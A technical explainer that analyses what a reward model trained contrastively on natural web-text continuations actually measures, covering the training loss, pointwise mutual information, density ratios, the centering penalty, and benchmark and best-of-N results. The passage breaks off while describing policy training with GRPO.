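# What a contrastively trained reward model measures when its positives are natural continuations

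## How a reward model is trained on natural continuations

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which developers treat as a measure of how good the response is. Reward models are a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for turning a language model, which by itself only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. In best-of-N selection, developers sample N responses to the same prompt and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they train the language model that writes the responses, called the policy, to produce responses that score higher. In both cases, errors in the score lead to errors in the responses. For example, if a reward model gives long answers higher scores, a policy trained on it will write long answers even when users don't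 want them.

### Human comparisons and their drawbacks

Most reward models learn from human comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, developers then take an existing language model and attach a small linear layer that converts its final internal state into one number. They fit the whole network to the annotators' choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. In that model the probability that a judge picks the first response over the second is σ(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the two scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the loss

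$$-\log \sigma(s^{+} - s^{-}),$$

where s⁺ is the score of the response marked as better (the positive) and s⁻ the score of the other (the negative). When the two scores are equal the loss is log 2, about 0.69. A lead of 2 for the positive brings it down to 0.13, and a deficit of 2 pushes it up to 2.13.

This loss depends only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every response's score changes nothing, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to the other responses' scores. The loss can also use comparisons from any source, as long as one response in each pair is labeled "better". Lambert points out that even when human annotators supply the label, the chosen response is often only better than the alternative they were shown, not correct in any absolute sense, so both responses may be wrong.

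Collecting human labels is slow and expensive. Lambert puts the cost of a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and expects the buyer to throw out a good part of the early batches. It is cheaper to have a language model judge the responses. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, estimated the cost of this for ten public preference datasets with about 849,000 pairs in total. At the list prices of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, writing the responses would cost about $3,700 and judging them $1,980. That is less than a cent per pair, so cost is a rather weak argument against machine labels.

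The better argument against both is that the labels can be unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree and that an annotator may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Lambert's list of known biases includes preferences for long answers, certain kinds of formatting and agreement with the user's opinions. A reward model trained on such choices learns the biases along with the judgement. Fan and colleagues also worry that as models improve, people will be able to assess less of the models' writing, a problem that better annotation cannot fix.

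Researchers have tried several ways to do without the labels. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) covers rewards from checking a response against a known answer or a test suite, and from the policy's own behaviour, such as how often its sampled answers agree. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) pre-train a reward model to measure the difference between two policies, so that its score can steer one policy towards another. Fan and colleagues take their comparisons from ordinary web pages, which nobody wrote as answers to a prompt. They assume that the text that actually comes next in a document is a better response to what precedes it than text from somewhere else.

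### From web pages to comparisons

Fan and colleagues train the reward model on mathematical web text from two public collections, FineMath and InfiMM-WebMath-40B, both filtered from the Common Crawl archive of the web. They use the "4plus" subset of each, which holds the higher-quality entries. Whole pages are therefore selected for quality before training, but no continuation is marked as better than another. The team chose mathematics for convenience, because it let them separate tests inside the training domain from tests outside it. The method itself would run on any text.

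They join the pages end to end into one long stream and cut the stream into chunks of 1,536 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The first 512 tokens of a chunk form the prefix, which plays the part of the prompt. The remaining 1,024 form the continuation, which plays the part of the response. (The paper's description of the algorithm has a random breakpoint, but the experiments use this fixed one.)

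The cut does not follow sentence or page boundaries, so a prefix can stop in the middle of a clause, and a continuation can begin on one page and finish on another. Continuations must cross pages fairly often, since many web pages are shorter than a chunk. One sample page that Fan and colleagues print, a word problem about the height of a room followed by similar exercises, is only a few hundred words long. If a chunk begins at the top of such a page, much of its "true" continuation comes from whatever page was next in the stream.

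Next, the reward model takes a batch of B chunks and scores every prefix with every continuation, which gives a B × B grid of scores. The diagonal holds the true pairs. Every other entry pairs a prefix with the continuation of a different chunk, and these mismatches are the in-batch negatives. The team trained three of the four networks with B = 32, which gives 32 true pairs and 992 mismatches. For the largest network, they used B = 8 to save computing power, which leaves 56 mismatches.

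The Bradley–Terry loss then compares each true pair with each mismatch that has the same prefix. Writing xᵢ for the i-th prefix, yᵢ for its true continuation and s(x, y) for the score, the loss for a batch is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \log \sigma\big(s(x_i, y_i) - s(x_i, y_j)\big).$$

This is the loss for human comparisons, averaged over all the comparisons in the grid. The text that actually came next replaces the response the annotator preferred.

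Each continuation in the grid serves once as a positive and B − 1 times as a negative, so the reward model can't reduce its loss by scoring continuations on their quality alone. Suppose it ignored the prefix and gave high scores to clear, well-written continuations. It would correctly rank a clear continuation above a muddled one under the clear one's prefix, but it would make the same ranking, by the same margin, under the muddled one's prefix, where it is wrong. The average loss over the two comparisons is at least log 2, the loss of a model that gives every continuation the same score. The loss can fall below log 2 only if the score depends on how the prefix and continuation go together.

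What the network must notice about that fit depends on the negatives. The rule that supplies them, the negative sampler, is in this case just the composition of the batch. Fan and colleagues observe that many chunks in a batch are neighbours from the same web page, so a negative often shares its topic, vocabulary and layout with the true continuation. They count this as a strength, because crude cues of subject or style then fail to separate the two and the network has to fall back on finer ones, such as whether an argument carries on from where it stopped. Length is no help to the network either, since every continuation has exactly 1,024 tokens. (The responses that the finished reward model goes on to score do vary in length, and training has given it no practice with that.)

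The last ingredient is the centering penalty, an added loss on the squares of the scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{center}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[s(x_i,y_i)^2 + \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j\neq i} s(x_i,y_j)^2\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{center}}.$$

The penalty keeps scores near zero and limits the gap between them. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences, so without the penalty, all the scores for one prefix could drift up or down together. A network that already ranks a pair correctly could also keep lowering its loss by widening the gap indefinitely. With a penalty weight of 0.01, even a network that separated every true pair from every mismatch would reach its lowest loss at a gap of about 3.4, where the gain from widening it further equals the added penalty. Fan and colleagues report gaps of a similar size, around 4, in their own run.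 They want the limit because they suspect that a few extremely high scores do great harm in best-of-N selection, where one such score is enough to make the wrong response win.

The training run has a budget of only 11 million tokens, or about 7,200 chunks if each token counts once. With 32 chunks per batch, that gives about 220 network updates and roughly 220,000 comparisons. By contrast, the reward models that Fan and colleagues use as their strong baselines, from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), learned from 26 million curated preference pairs.

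A run this short cannot teach a network to read, but the four starting points were already language models. They had one to seven billion parameters, and two came from Meta's Llama 3.2 series and two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. The Qwen models had already been instruction-tuned, so "without human supervision" describes their reward training but not all of their earlier training. Even this short run improved the models' performance on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

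### Predictability, specificity and quality

These networks are trained without labels for response quality. To study what their scores measure, we need to name the properties they might measure, and most of those names come from corpus statistics.

Write p(y|x) for the probability that the response y follows the prompt x. Its logarithm is the *predictability* of the response. Write p(y) for the *marginal probability*, which is how probable the response is across the whole corpus when one ignores the prompt. It equals the average of p(y|x) over all prompts, with common prompts counting for more. The difference between the two logarithms is the *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI:

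$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}.$$

PMI measures how much the prompt raises the probability of the response. With base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits, and each bit is a doubling of that probability. At 0 bits the prompt makes no difference, and below 0 it makes the response less likely. PMI is symmetric, so it also measures how much the response raises the probability of the prompt. If PMI is high, someone who saw only the response could make a good guess at the prompt. This is close to what people mean when they call an answer specific, so this report uses *specificity*, the degree to which a response belongs to this prompt and not to others, to mean PMI. *Mutual information*, without the "pointwise", is the average PMI over all prompt–response pairs in the corpus. It is never negative, although the PMI of a single pair can be.

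*Quality* is how good the response is by a standard outside the corpus statistics, such as whether it is correct or whether a competent person would choose it. No formula in p(y|x) and p(y) defines it.

An invented example makes the differences concrete. Someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and there are six replies:

| Reply | Content | $\log_2 p(y \mid x)$ | $\log_2 p(y)$ | PMI (bits) | Quality |
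|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A generic courtesy: "Thanks for your question!" | −10 | −11 | 1 | No help |
| B | Correct plain advice: blot it, then wash it in cool water with wool detergent | −30 | −45 | 15 | Good |
| C | Wrong advice on the same topic: scrub it with hot water and bleach | −32 | −47 | 15 | Harmful |
| D | The question repeated word for word | −12 | −50 | 38 | No help |
| E | A random string of characters | −80 | −80 | 0 | No help |
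| F | Correct advice with much detail tied to the prompt: why wool mats when rubbed, what to do about the wine's colour, how to dry a jumper flat | −50 | −75 | 25 | Best |

The courtesy ranks first by predictability, followed by the repeated question, the plain advice, the wrong advice, the detailed advice and the random string. The detailed advice is the best reply but ranks fifth, largely because it is long. Each additional token multiplies the reply's probability by a factor below one, so a long reply is improbable no matter how sensible it is.

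PMI changes the order, putting the repeated question first by a wide margin. Few people would write that sentence unprompted, but it is easy to repeat once it is in the prompt, which raises its probability by a factor of 2³⁸, or about 275 billion. The detailed advice moves up to second place because the wool, the wine and the jumper all tie it to the question. The courtesy drops almost to the bottom because it could follow nearly anything.

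The plain advice and the wrong advice tie at 15 bits. The wrong advice is four times rarer than the correct advice both after this prompt and in the corpus as a whole, so the factor of four cancels. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on images and captions from an overlapping team, presents a small mathematical model with the same cancellation. In that model, the share of correct captions is the same for every image and topic, so PMI gives correct and incorrect captions on one topic equal scores. The result applies to text by analogy, and only as far as the same condition holds. If bad advice about wine stains were especially rare after a direct question about wine stains, PMI would favour the good advice.

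Ranking the replies by quality gives a different order from either column. The two correct replies come first, with the detailed one ahead. The wrong advice comes last, below the random string, because it could harm the jumper and the random string would not.

How a reward model trained by the recipe of Fan and colleagues ranks the six replies would help show what it measures. It is measuring specificity if it scores the repeated question highest, and predictability if it scores the courtesy highest. If the two pieces of correct advice come first and the wrong advice last, the model has learned something about quality, even though none of its labels were about quality. Theory points to PMI, since Li and colleagues state that when the negatives are drawn independently from the whole corpus, the ideal score equals PMI plus a term that depends only on the prompt. But the negatives Fan and colleagues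 use are often neighbours from the same page, and they train their networks for about 220 updates rather than to an ideal minimum. The score may therefore follow none of the columns, and instead reflect whatever distinguished true continuations from the mismatched ones in the batch.

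## What score minimises the training loss

If training has unlimited text and the reward model can give any score to any response, we can calculate the score that minimises the loss. It depends only on how often each response appears as a positive and how often as a negative. Real reward models get a few thousand passages and a couple of hundred updates, so their scores can be far from this ideal.

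### The ideal score

For a fixed prompt x, let P(y) be the probability that the positive is the response y, and Q(y) the probability that a negative is y. For two responses a and b, let δ = s(a) − s(b) be a's lead over b in score. When the positive leads the negative by z, the Bradley–Terry loss is ℓ(z) = −log σ(z).

The two responses can meet in training in two ways. With probability P(a)Q(b), a is the positive and b the negative, and the loss is ℓ(δ). With probability P(b)Q(a) the roles are swapped, and the loss is ℓ(−δ). Together these meetings add

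$$P(a)Q(b)\,\ell(\delta) + P(b)Q(a)\,\ell(-\delta)$$

to the expected loss. The first term falls as δ grows and the second rises, so the sum has a lowest point in between. The derivative of ℓ(z) is −σ(−z), so at the lowest point

$$-P(a)Q(b)\,\sigma(-\delta) + P(b)Q(a)\,\sigma(\delta) = 0.$$

Since σ(δ)/σ(−δ) = e^δ, the solution is

$$\delta^{*} = \log\frac{P(a)Q(b)}{P(b)Q(a)} = \log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)} - \log\frac{P(b)}{Q(b)}.$$

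The training loss is lowest when a's score exceeds b's by the log of the odds that a, rather than b, is the positive when the two are compared. If a is the positive in eight out of nine comparisons, the best difference is log 8, or about 2.1. A larger difference would reduce the total loss on those eight comparisons by less than it would increase the loss on the ninth.

The last expression is a number for a minus the same kind of number for b, so a single score can give every pair its best lead at once:

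$$s^{*}(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} + c(x).$$

Here q(y|x) is the probability that the negative sampler supplies y for the prompt x, and c(x) can be any number that depends only on the prompt. The fraction is called the density ratio. If the negatives come from the corpus at large, whatever the prompt, then q(y|x) is the marginal probability p(y), and the ideal score is PMI plus the offset c(x). (Scores use natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat. One bit is 0.69 nats.)

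After the earlier question about red wine on a wool jumper, the plain advice is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as probable as the detailed advice. But it is 2³⁰ times as common in the corpus, so it turns up far more often as a negative. If one of the two replies were the positive for this prompt and the other a negative, the detailed advice would be the positive 1,024 times as often as the plain advice, so its ideal lead in score is log 1,024, or about 6.9.

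It would take about 2⁹⁵ comparisons to produce that pairing once, and the run by Fan and colleagues had about 2¹⁸. A network can only learn the right lead in score by generalising from other texts, and the formula doesn't predict how well it will do so.

### Where the result comes from, and its conditions

The result is older than its use in reward models. Li and colleagues, who prove a version for their own loss, trace it to noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010. In the original method, a classifier labels a single sample as data or noise. In the ranking version of Ma and Collins (2018), the classifier picks the data sample from a pair, which is the same task as a Bradley–Terry comparison. Van den Oord and colleagues (2018) used a choice among K candidates in contrastive predictive coding, a method for learning representations. They connected their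 loss, known as InfoNCE, to mutual information, as did Poole and colleagues (2019).

The text loss leaves the offset c(x) free because Fan and colleagues only compare continuations of the same prefix. Li and colleagues also compare the caption of one image with rejected captions of other images, which leaves only one constant free for the whole dataset. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) show in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE leaves the same offset free as the text loss. They remove this freedom by adding an "anchor" case, in which every candidate is noise, to the classification task. The offset does not affect best-of-N selection, where all the candidates answer one prompt, but it makes scores for different prompts incomparable.

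The derivation multiplies P(a) by Q(b), which is correct only if the negative is independent of the positive once the prompt is fixed. Neighbouring chunks from one web page break this condition, since later text on a page depends on earlier text. The best lead of a over b is then the log of the ratio between how often a beats b and how often b beats a, and there may be no single score that produces all these leads. In an example from Li and colleagues, an eighth of the comparisons pair a response with an edited copy of itself as the negative. This lowers the best lead between two responses from log 16 to log 11, or from about 2.8 to 2.4, but doesn't change their order.

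The ideal score can also depend on nuisance features, which are properties such as length that have nothing to do with how good a response is. Li and colleagues credit the NeurIPS 2026 version of the paper by Fan and colleagues with an "invariance theorem" that gives the weight of a nuisance feature in the ideal score. (The March 2026 version has no such theorem.) They describe their own Proposition 1 as a restatement of it for their loss. Under Proposition 1, length drops out of the density ratio if it has the same distribution among positives and negatives *with the same content*; matching the overall length distributions isn't enough.

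In Li and colleagues' example, half of all positives and half of all negatives are long. Proofs are mostly long and definitions mostly short among the positives, and the reverse is true among the negatives. A long proof is four times as common among positives as among negatives, and a short proof is a quarter as common. The ideal score is therefore log 16 higher for a long proof than for a short one, even though positives are no longer than negatives on average. The same would hold for formatting, spelling or any other feature that varies between web pages.

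### Why training can stop early

The density ratio minimises the loss exactly, but the loss is almost flat around it when the ratios are large. The known ceiling on InfoNCE estimates of mutual information is one sign of this. The estimate is log K minus the average classification loss over K candidates. That loss can't be negative, so the estimate can't exceed log K, which is 5 bits (3.5 nats) for 32 candidates.

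Ryu and colleagues prove a tighter limit, which keeps the estimate below the true value even when the true value is below the ceiling. If the true value is 2 bits, for example, the estimate can be at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 with 64. Above the ceiling, the estimate carries almost no information about the true value. With 32 candidates, it can be at most 4.999 bits for a true value of 15 bits and 5.000 for a true value of 38.

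The loss that Fan and colleagues use has an even lower ceiling. Ryu and colleagues treat the ranking version of noise-contrastive estimation as InfoNCE with K = 2. The text loss averages such two-way choices, so its ceiling should be log 2, or one bit. A larger batch gives more comparisons per update but doesn't raise the ceiling.

These ceilings limit the estimate read off the loss, not the scores. The ideal lead can be 26 nats or more, but getting such a large lead right barely reduces the loss. Raising a lead from 10 to 26 nats lowers the loss on that comparison by less than 0.00005.

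The gradient also shrinks as the positive's lead grows. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) write the update from one comparison as the prediction error multiplied by how strongly the network's parameters affect the difference between the two scores. The prediction error is σ(−d), where d is the positive's current lead. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 at a lead of 2, 0.018 at a lead of 4 and 0.00005 at a lead of 10. Once the positive leads by 10, the comparison has practically no further effect on the network, even if the ideal lead is 25 and the current lead comes from a cue as crude as a shared topic.

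Whether a crude cue is enough depends on how many mismatches it fails to catch. Suppose it gives the positive a lead of 6 in 95% of comparisons and no lead in the other 5%. The prediction errors in that 5% then add up to about ten times those in the 95%, so most of the remaining gradient comes from pairs where the cue fails. On this account the fading gradient is helpful, because it shifts training towards finer distinctions.

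Xie and colleagues found that the second factor in the update works against this, because it grows with the distance between the network's internal representations of the two responses. Among comparisons with nearly the same prediction error, those whose responses were farther apart produced larger gradients. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs, which often differ by a single mistake, were closest together and had the weakest gradients on average. They corrected for distance by dividing each comparison's loss by it, and gained more than 5% on the reasoning category.

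They worked with ordinary preference data, but the finding probably carries over to continuations. Two neighbouring chunks of one algebra page should have similar representations, and a chunk from a page on optics should be further away. The neighbours then give weaker updates than their prediction errors alone would suggest. (The Adam optimiser, which Fan and colleagues use, rescales the overall update but doesn't restore the balance between comparisons in a batch.)

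The choice of negatives creates a trade-off for the PMI interpretation. PMI is the ideal score when the negatives come from the whole corpus, but most of those negatives are easy, and a network can separate them from the positives without learning a score close to PMI. Neighbouring chunks require finer distinctions, but using them as negatives changes the ideal score, so that it is no longer PMI.

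Li and colleagues trained a model to prefer an image's own caption to captions of other images, which are easy negatives. The model reached 99% accuracy on that task, but it scored below the model they had started from on a benchmark of multimodal preferences. They attributed the drop to shortcuts based on length and style. This is evidence about text only by analogy, and Fan and colleagues did see gains on RewardBench. Still, the image result shows that a model can reach near-perfect accuracy on its training comparisons without learning anything useful.

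The best evidence about when learning slows down on text is a validation curve from Fan and colleagues. The average gap between the scores of true and mismatched continuations levelled off after 1.5 to 2 million tokens, both with and without the centering penalty. At 32 chunks per update, that is 30 to 40 updates out of roughly 220. The network may have kept improving on difficult pairs after that, because such improvement would barely change the average gap.

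The small dataset also causes a problem, because long prefixes rarely recur and nearly every prefix has exactly one true continuation. That continuation is the positive in every comparison for its prefix, so a network could push the loss towards zero by memorising the pairs and increasing the score gaps without limit. The network learns the density ratio only if it treats similar prefixes alike, so that one passage's continuation counts as evidence about another's. A short training run from a pre-trained model encourages this, but does not determine which passages the network will treat as similar.

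Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, raise a related worry about preference data, where each response is compared with only a few others. They establish a convergence rate for Bradley–Terry reward models, which describes how the error shrinks as the data grow. In Fan and colleagues' grid, comparisons are especially sparse for mismatched pairs. In a single pass over the data, each mismatched pair is compared only once, with the true continuation of its prefix.

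### What the centering penalty changes

The ideal score so far ignores the centering penalty. When pairs are perfectly separable, the penalty limits the gap m between positive and negative scores to about 3.4, the solution of σ(−m) = 0.01m, with the positives at 1.68 and the negatives at −1.68. The penalty also removes the free offset, so at the minimum, the average score of the positives for each prompt is exactly minus the average score of the negatives.

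The order of the responses survives. To see this, take one response y with density ratio r = P(y)/Q(y) and score t, and write λ = 0.01 for the weight of the penalty. Let u(t) be the average of σ(s(b) − t) over the negatives b, which is the upward pull on t when y is the positive. Let v(t) be the average of σ(t − s(a)) over the positives a, which is the downward pull when y is a negative. Setting the derivative of the penalised loss to zero gives

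$$r = \frac{v(t) + 2\lambda t}{u(t) - 2\lambda t}.$$

The numerator rises with t and the denominator falls. They have the same sign because r is positive, and their sum, u(t) + v(t), is positive, so both are positive. Among responses to the same prompt, a higher score therefore always means a higher density ratio.

But the spacing changes a lot. The next table applies the formula to the six replies about the jumper. It assumes negatives drawn from the whole corpus, a zero offset in the score without the penalty, and typical positives and negatives at 1.68 and −1.68.

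| Reply | PMI (bits) | Ideal score without penalty | Ideal score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: the question repeated | 38 | 26.3 | 1.6796 |
| F: correct, detailed advice | 25 | 17.3 | 1.6796 |
| B: correct, plain advice | 15 | 10.4 | 1.6793 |
| C: wrong advice | 15 | 10.4 | 1.6793 |
| A: generic courtesy | 1 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| E: random string | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detailed advice scores 6.9 higher than the plain advice without the penalty, and 0.0003 higher with it. Any real network makes errors far larger than the second gap. The penalised ideal still separates replies that belong to the prompt from replies that could go anywhere, but it is nearly constant among those that clearly belong, so in practice their order would depend on the network's errors. A network that scored the repeated question slightly below the detailed advice could be very close to the penalised ideal, even though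 the two replies differ by 13 bits of PMI.

An experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that their trained networks are not close to either ideal. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, which the penalty preserves, so an ideal reward model would choose the same responses with or without it. But when the team selected among an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to GSM8K, a test set of grade-school mathematics problems, their summary measure of best-of-N accuracy rose by 5.2 with the penalty and 2.8 without it. The penalised reward model improved as N grew and then levelled off, while the unpenalised one peaked at a small N and eventually did worse than choosing at random.

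The penalty must therefore have helped by changing how the network differs from the ideal. The extreme scores that Fan and colleagues wanted to prevent would explain why selection got worse with more candidates, since each extra candidate is another chance of getting an extreme score.

### Responses unlike the training text

These results apply only to responses that can appear in training. Li and colleagues explicitly assume that any response that can occur as a positive can also occur as a negative, and vice versa. They point out that their own negatives break this assumption, because a caption of another image has probability zero for this one. If a response can only be a positive, the unpenalised loss keeps falling as its score rises relative to the negatives' scores, so no finite score minimises it. If a response can be neither a positive nor a negative, its score does not appear in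 the loss and can take any value.

Many of the replies that a policy writes could appear somewhere on the web, but the probability is far too small to produce an example in 7,000 chunks, so it has no influence on training. Fan and colleagues trained the reward models on chunks of mathematical web pages, then used them to choose among step-by-step solutions with a labelled final answer, among responses to detailed formatting instructions, and among replies to the question of whether a statement is hateful. For the hateful-statement question, the policy was told to reply yes or no and had at most 20 tokens.

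Length is the clearest example of a feature whose effect on the score is left undetermined by the loss, because it never varies in training. Li and colleagues note that comparisons which hold a nuisance feature fixed leave its weight undetermined. In their image experiments, the negative matched the original's length in about two thirds of the pairs. The same training recipe produced a two-billion-parameter model whose scores fell with length (correlation −0.57) and an eight-billion-parameter model whose scores rose with it (0.44). On a length-sensitive part of the benchmark, the smaller model's accuracy was 99.8% and the larger model's was 19%. The text networks' training data contained even less information about length.

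The penalty doesn't protect against this either, because it applies only to the scores of training pairs. A penalised network whose scores stay between −2 and 2 on web text could still score a policy's reply at 10.

The network itself determines the score of an unfamiliar reply. Its last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the network's internal state. Xie and colleagues' formula shows that each comparison moves the weights along the difference between the internal states of the positive and the negative, in proportion to the prediction error. Li and colleagues, who train only the last layer, prove that with a fixed penalty on the weights, the best weights are an average of such differences that gives more weight to pairs the model still tends to misorder. Fan and colleagues train the whole network, so that result doesn't apply directly to their model. But its last layer receives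 the same kind of update, and the score of a new reply likewise depends on how far its internal state lies in the direction that separated true continuations from mismatches.

That direction can carry over to unfamiliar replies if the pre-trained model represents "this follows from what came before" in a similar way for a web page and for a chat answer. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that it does to some extent. Best-of-N accuracy generally rose with N on all four of their test sets, including the one with yes-or-no replies. The gains were small or absent, though, for their three-billion-parameter Llama reward model when the weakest policy wrote the candidates. The density-ratio formula can't explain the gains on its own, since it barely constrains the score of a one-word reply to a question about hate speech.

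## The view that the score tracks quality

Fan and colleagues see their results as evidence that the score tracks quality. They suggest that much of the supervision usually credited to human preferences "may already be latent in large text corpora". The idea is that people mostly write continuations that follow from what came before. A worked solution uses the formula introduced a few lines earlier, and a forum reply usually answers the question above it. Web pages contain many mistakes, but if sound continuations outnumber unsound ones, a network that learns which text belongs after a passage may also learn something about which responses are good.

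Their precedent is *ELECTRA* (2020), in which Clark and colleagues trained a language model to tell which words in a passage were original and which a small second model had replaced with plausible alternatives. Fan and colleagues conclude that the coherence of ordinary text is a reusable training signal, though they acknowledge that ELECTRA doesn't score competing responses. Developers who use ELECTRA also train it further on labelled examples of their task. It is therefore a better precedent for using web text as a first stage of training than for trusting the resulting score without further training.

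Fan and colleagues also ran the comparison in the other direction. They scored a sample of their web pairs with a Skywork reward model trained on curated preferences, and the true continuations averaged about 4 points higher than the mismatched ones. So a model of human preferences does reward relevance, but relevance is the easy part of judging a response. The harder test is whether a model trained on continuations can rank relevant responses by quality.

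### Gains on RewardBench 2

The main evidence comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model scores one correct response and three incorrect ones, and it passes if the correct one scores highest. Random scores would pass 25% of these prompts. In a small subset called Ties, each prompt has several correct answers. The overall score is the unweighted average of the scores on six subsets.

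Fan and colleagues trained their three-billion-parameter Llama network on FineMath and compared it with the same network before reward training, when its scoring layer still had random weights. Accuracy rose by 16.1 points on the mathematics subset, 5.4 on safety, 7.4 on the other four subsets together and 7.7 overall.

The mathematics result is the best evidence for the quality view. All four responses attempt the same problem, so a network can't use topic to identify the correct one. Malik and colleagues checked every example in this subset by hand, and most of the benchmark's prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so the network is unlikely to have been trained on them. The subset has only 183 prompts, but a gain of 16.1 points means the network picks the correct response on about 29 more of them, which is too many to attribute to the choice of prompts.

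The safety gain is more surprising, since mathematical text contains little about when to refuse a request. It is also easier to explain without assuming that the score tracks quality. In this subset, the correct response refuses the request and the three wrong ones comply. Refusals tend to be short and to use stock phrases, so almost any change in how the network scores length or tone would raise or lower its accuracy here. Fan and colleagues don't report a check for this.

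The figure for the other four subsets combines very different tests. In the Factuality subset, the wrong responses contain factual errors, some of them deliberately subtle. In the Focus subset, the wrong responses are off-topic, because Malik and colleagues had a language model alter the prompt slightly before other models answered it. A network that recognised only whether a response fits its prompt could improve on Focus without learning anything about facts, so the combined gain of 7.4 points doesn't show whether the network got better at detecting factual errors or only at detecting off-topic responses.

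Better text also gave a better reward model. The same network gained 7.7 points overall when trained on FineMath and 5.3 when trained on InfiMM-WebMath. FineMath's developers had already found that it worked better than InfiMM-WebMath for ordinary language-model training, and they attributed this to the quality of the mathematics. These results support the quality view only loosely, because the training loss doesn't directly reward clear writing. Perhaps the steps on better pages depend more closely on one another, which would give the network more to learn about whether a continuation fits.

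The difference between the collections is also small. The limited number of prompts alone gives each overall score a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the comparison uses only one run per collection. Using smaller batches, or cutting only at sentence boundaries, reduced the gain far more, to about one point, although neither makes the text worse.

The scores are modest in absolute terms. The Llama networks scored 33.2% with one billion parameters and 36.2% with three billion, and the Qwen networks scored 46.2% with three billion and 57.0% with seven billion. The best model that Malik and colleagues tested in 2025, a Skywork model with eight billion parameters, scored 84.1%. In *Skill-RM* (2026), a judging system built on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters scored 85.0%. Even the smallest Skywork model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 61.3%. Fan and colleagues note that all their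 networks rank in the top ten for their size, but the Llama network with three billion parameters is ninth of twelve.

Human comparisons don't guarantee a better result, though. On the same leaderboard, a three-billion-parameter model named for HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons, scored 25.0%, the same as guessing. InternLM2's seven-billion-parameter reward model scored 53.3%, below the larger Qwen network's score.

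The size of the gains is also uncertain. For the comparisons of training methods, Fan and colleagues report the highest accuracy each network reached during training. They therefore used the benchmark's own answers to choose which point in training to report, and the peaks for different subsets may come from different points. The starting accuracy also depends on the random weights of the scoring layer. Over five random seeds, the three-billion-parameter Llama network started at about 26% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.3% to 29.7%. The reported figures imply a start of 28.5%, near the top of that interval. The final score of 36.2% is well above the interval, so a lucky seed can't explain the gain. But the gain to that score would be 6.5 points from the top of the interval and about 14 points from the bottom.

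The Qwen networks started much higher. Fan and colleagues report that no network gained more than 7.7 points overall, so the seven-billion-parameter Qwen network must have scored at least 49% before training on any web continuations. This was partly luck, because flipping the sign of every weight in the random scoring layer would have reversed all its rankings. Still, no set of weights could have produced that score unless good and bad responses already differed in the network's internal state, and Qwen's developers had previously trained this network to follow instructions. Its final score is 32 points above chance, and it had at least 24 of those points before training on the web continuations.

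### Choosing among sampled responses

Whether a reward model picks good responses in use matters more than its benchmark score. Fan and colleagues had three Llama policies, with one, three and eight billion parameters, write up to 32 responses to each prompt, and let the reward model choose one. The prompts came from GSM8K and MATH500 (mathematics), Toxigen (questions about hateful statements) and IFEval (formatting instructions). All four have fixed criteria for a correct response, so they test quality only in the narrow sense of correctness.

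The seven-billion-parameter Qwen reward model gave larger and steadier improvements than the three-billion-parameter Llama one. The two Skywork baseline models were still better in most settings, but the Qwen model matched or beat at least one of them in several cases on MATH500 and Toxigen. That is a strong result for training on 11 million tokens of unlabelled text, although much of it may be due to the network used as the starting point.

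Fan and colleagues also found that the gap between the web-trained model and the Skywork models narrowed as the policy grew stronger. This may be because the web-trained model copes better with good responses, but a ceiling would also narrow the gap.

The eight-billion-parameter policy solves 87.6% of GSM8K on its own, which leaves little room for one reward model to do better than another. The summary measure is also generous, because it can never fall below the policy's own accuracy. It takes the best accuracy at any number of samples from 1 to 32, and with one sample the reward model has nothing to choose between.

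Evidence that benchmark scores predict a reward model's usefulness is mixed. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with success in best-of-N selection. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which trains models to score individual reasoning steps without labels, concludes that accuracy is an incomplete guide to usefulness. For images, Li and colleagues found that benchmark rank didn't predict best-of-N rank in either direction. If the same holds for text, a reward model that scores 36% or 57% may still be useful, but its usefulness wouldn't show that it judges quality well in general.

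### Training a policy against the score

Fan and colleagues then used the seven-billion-parameter Qwen reward model to train two Llama policies with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For each problem, the policy generates eight responses. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the above-average responses more likely. The team trained on the training problems from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested on the held-out problems.

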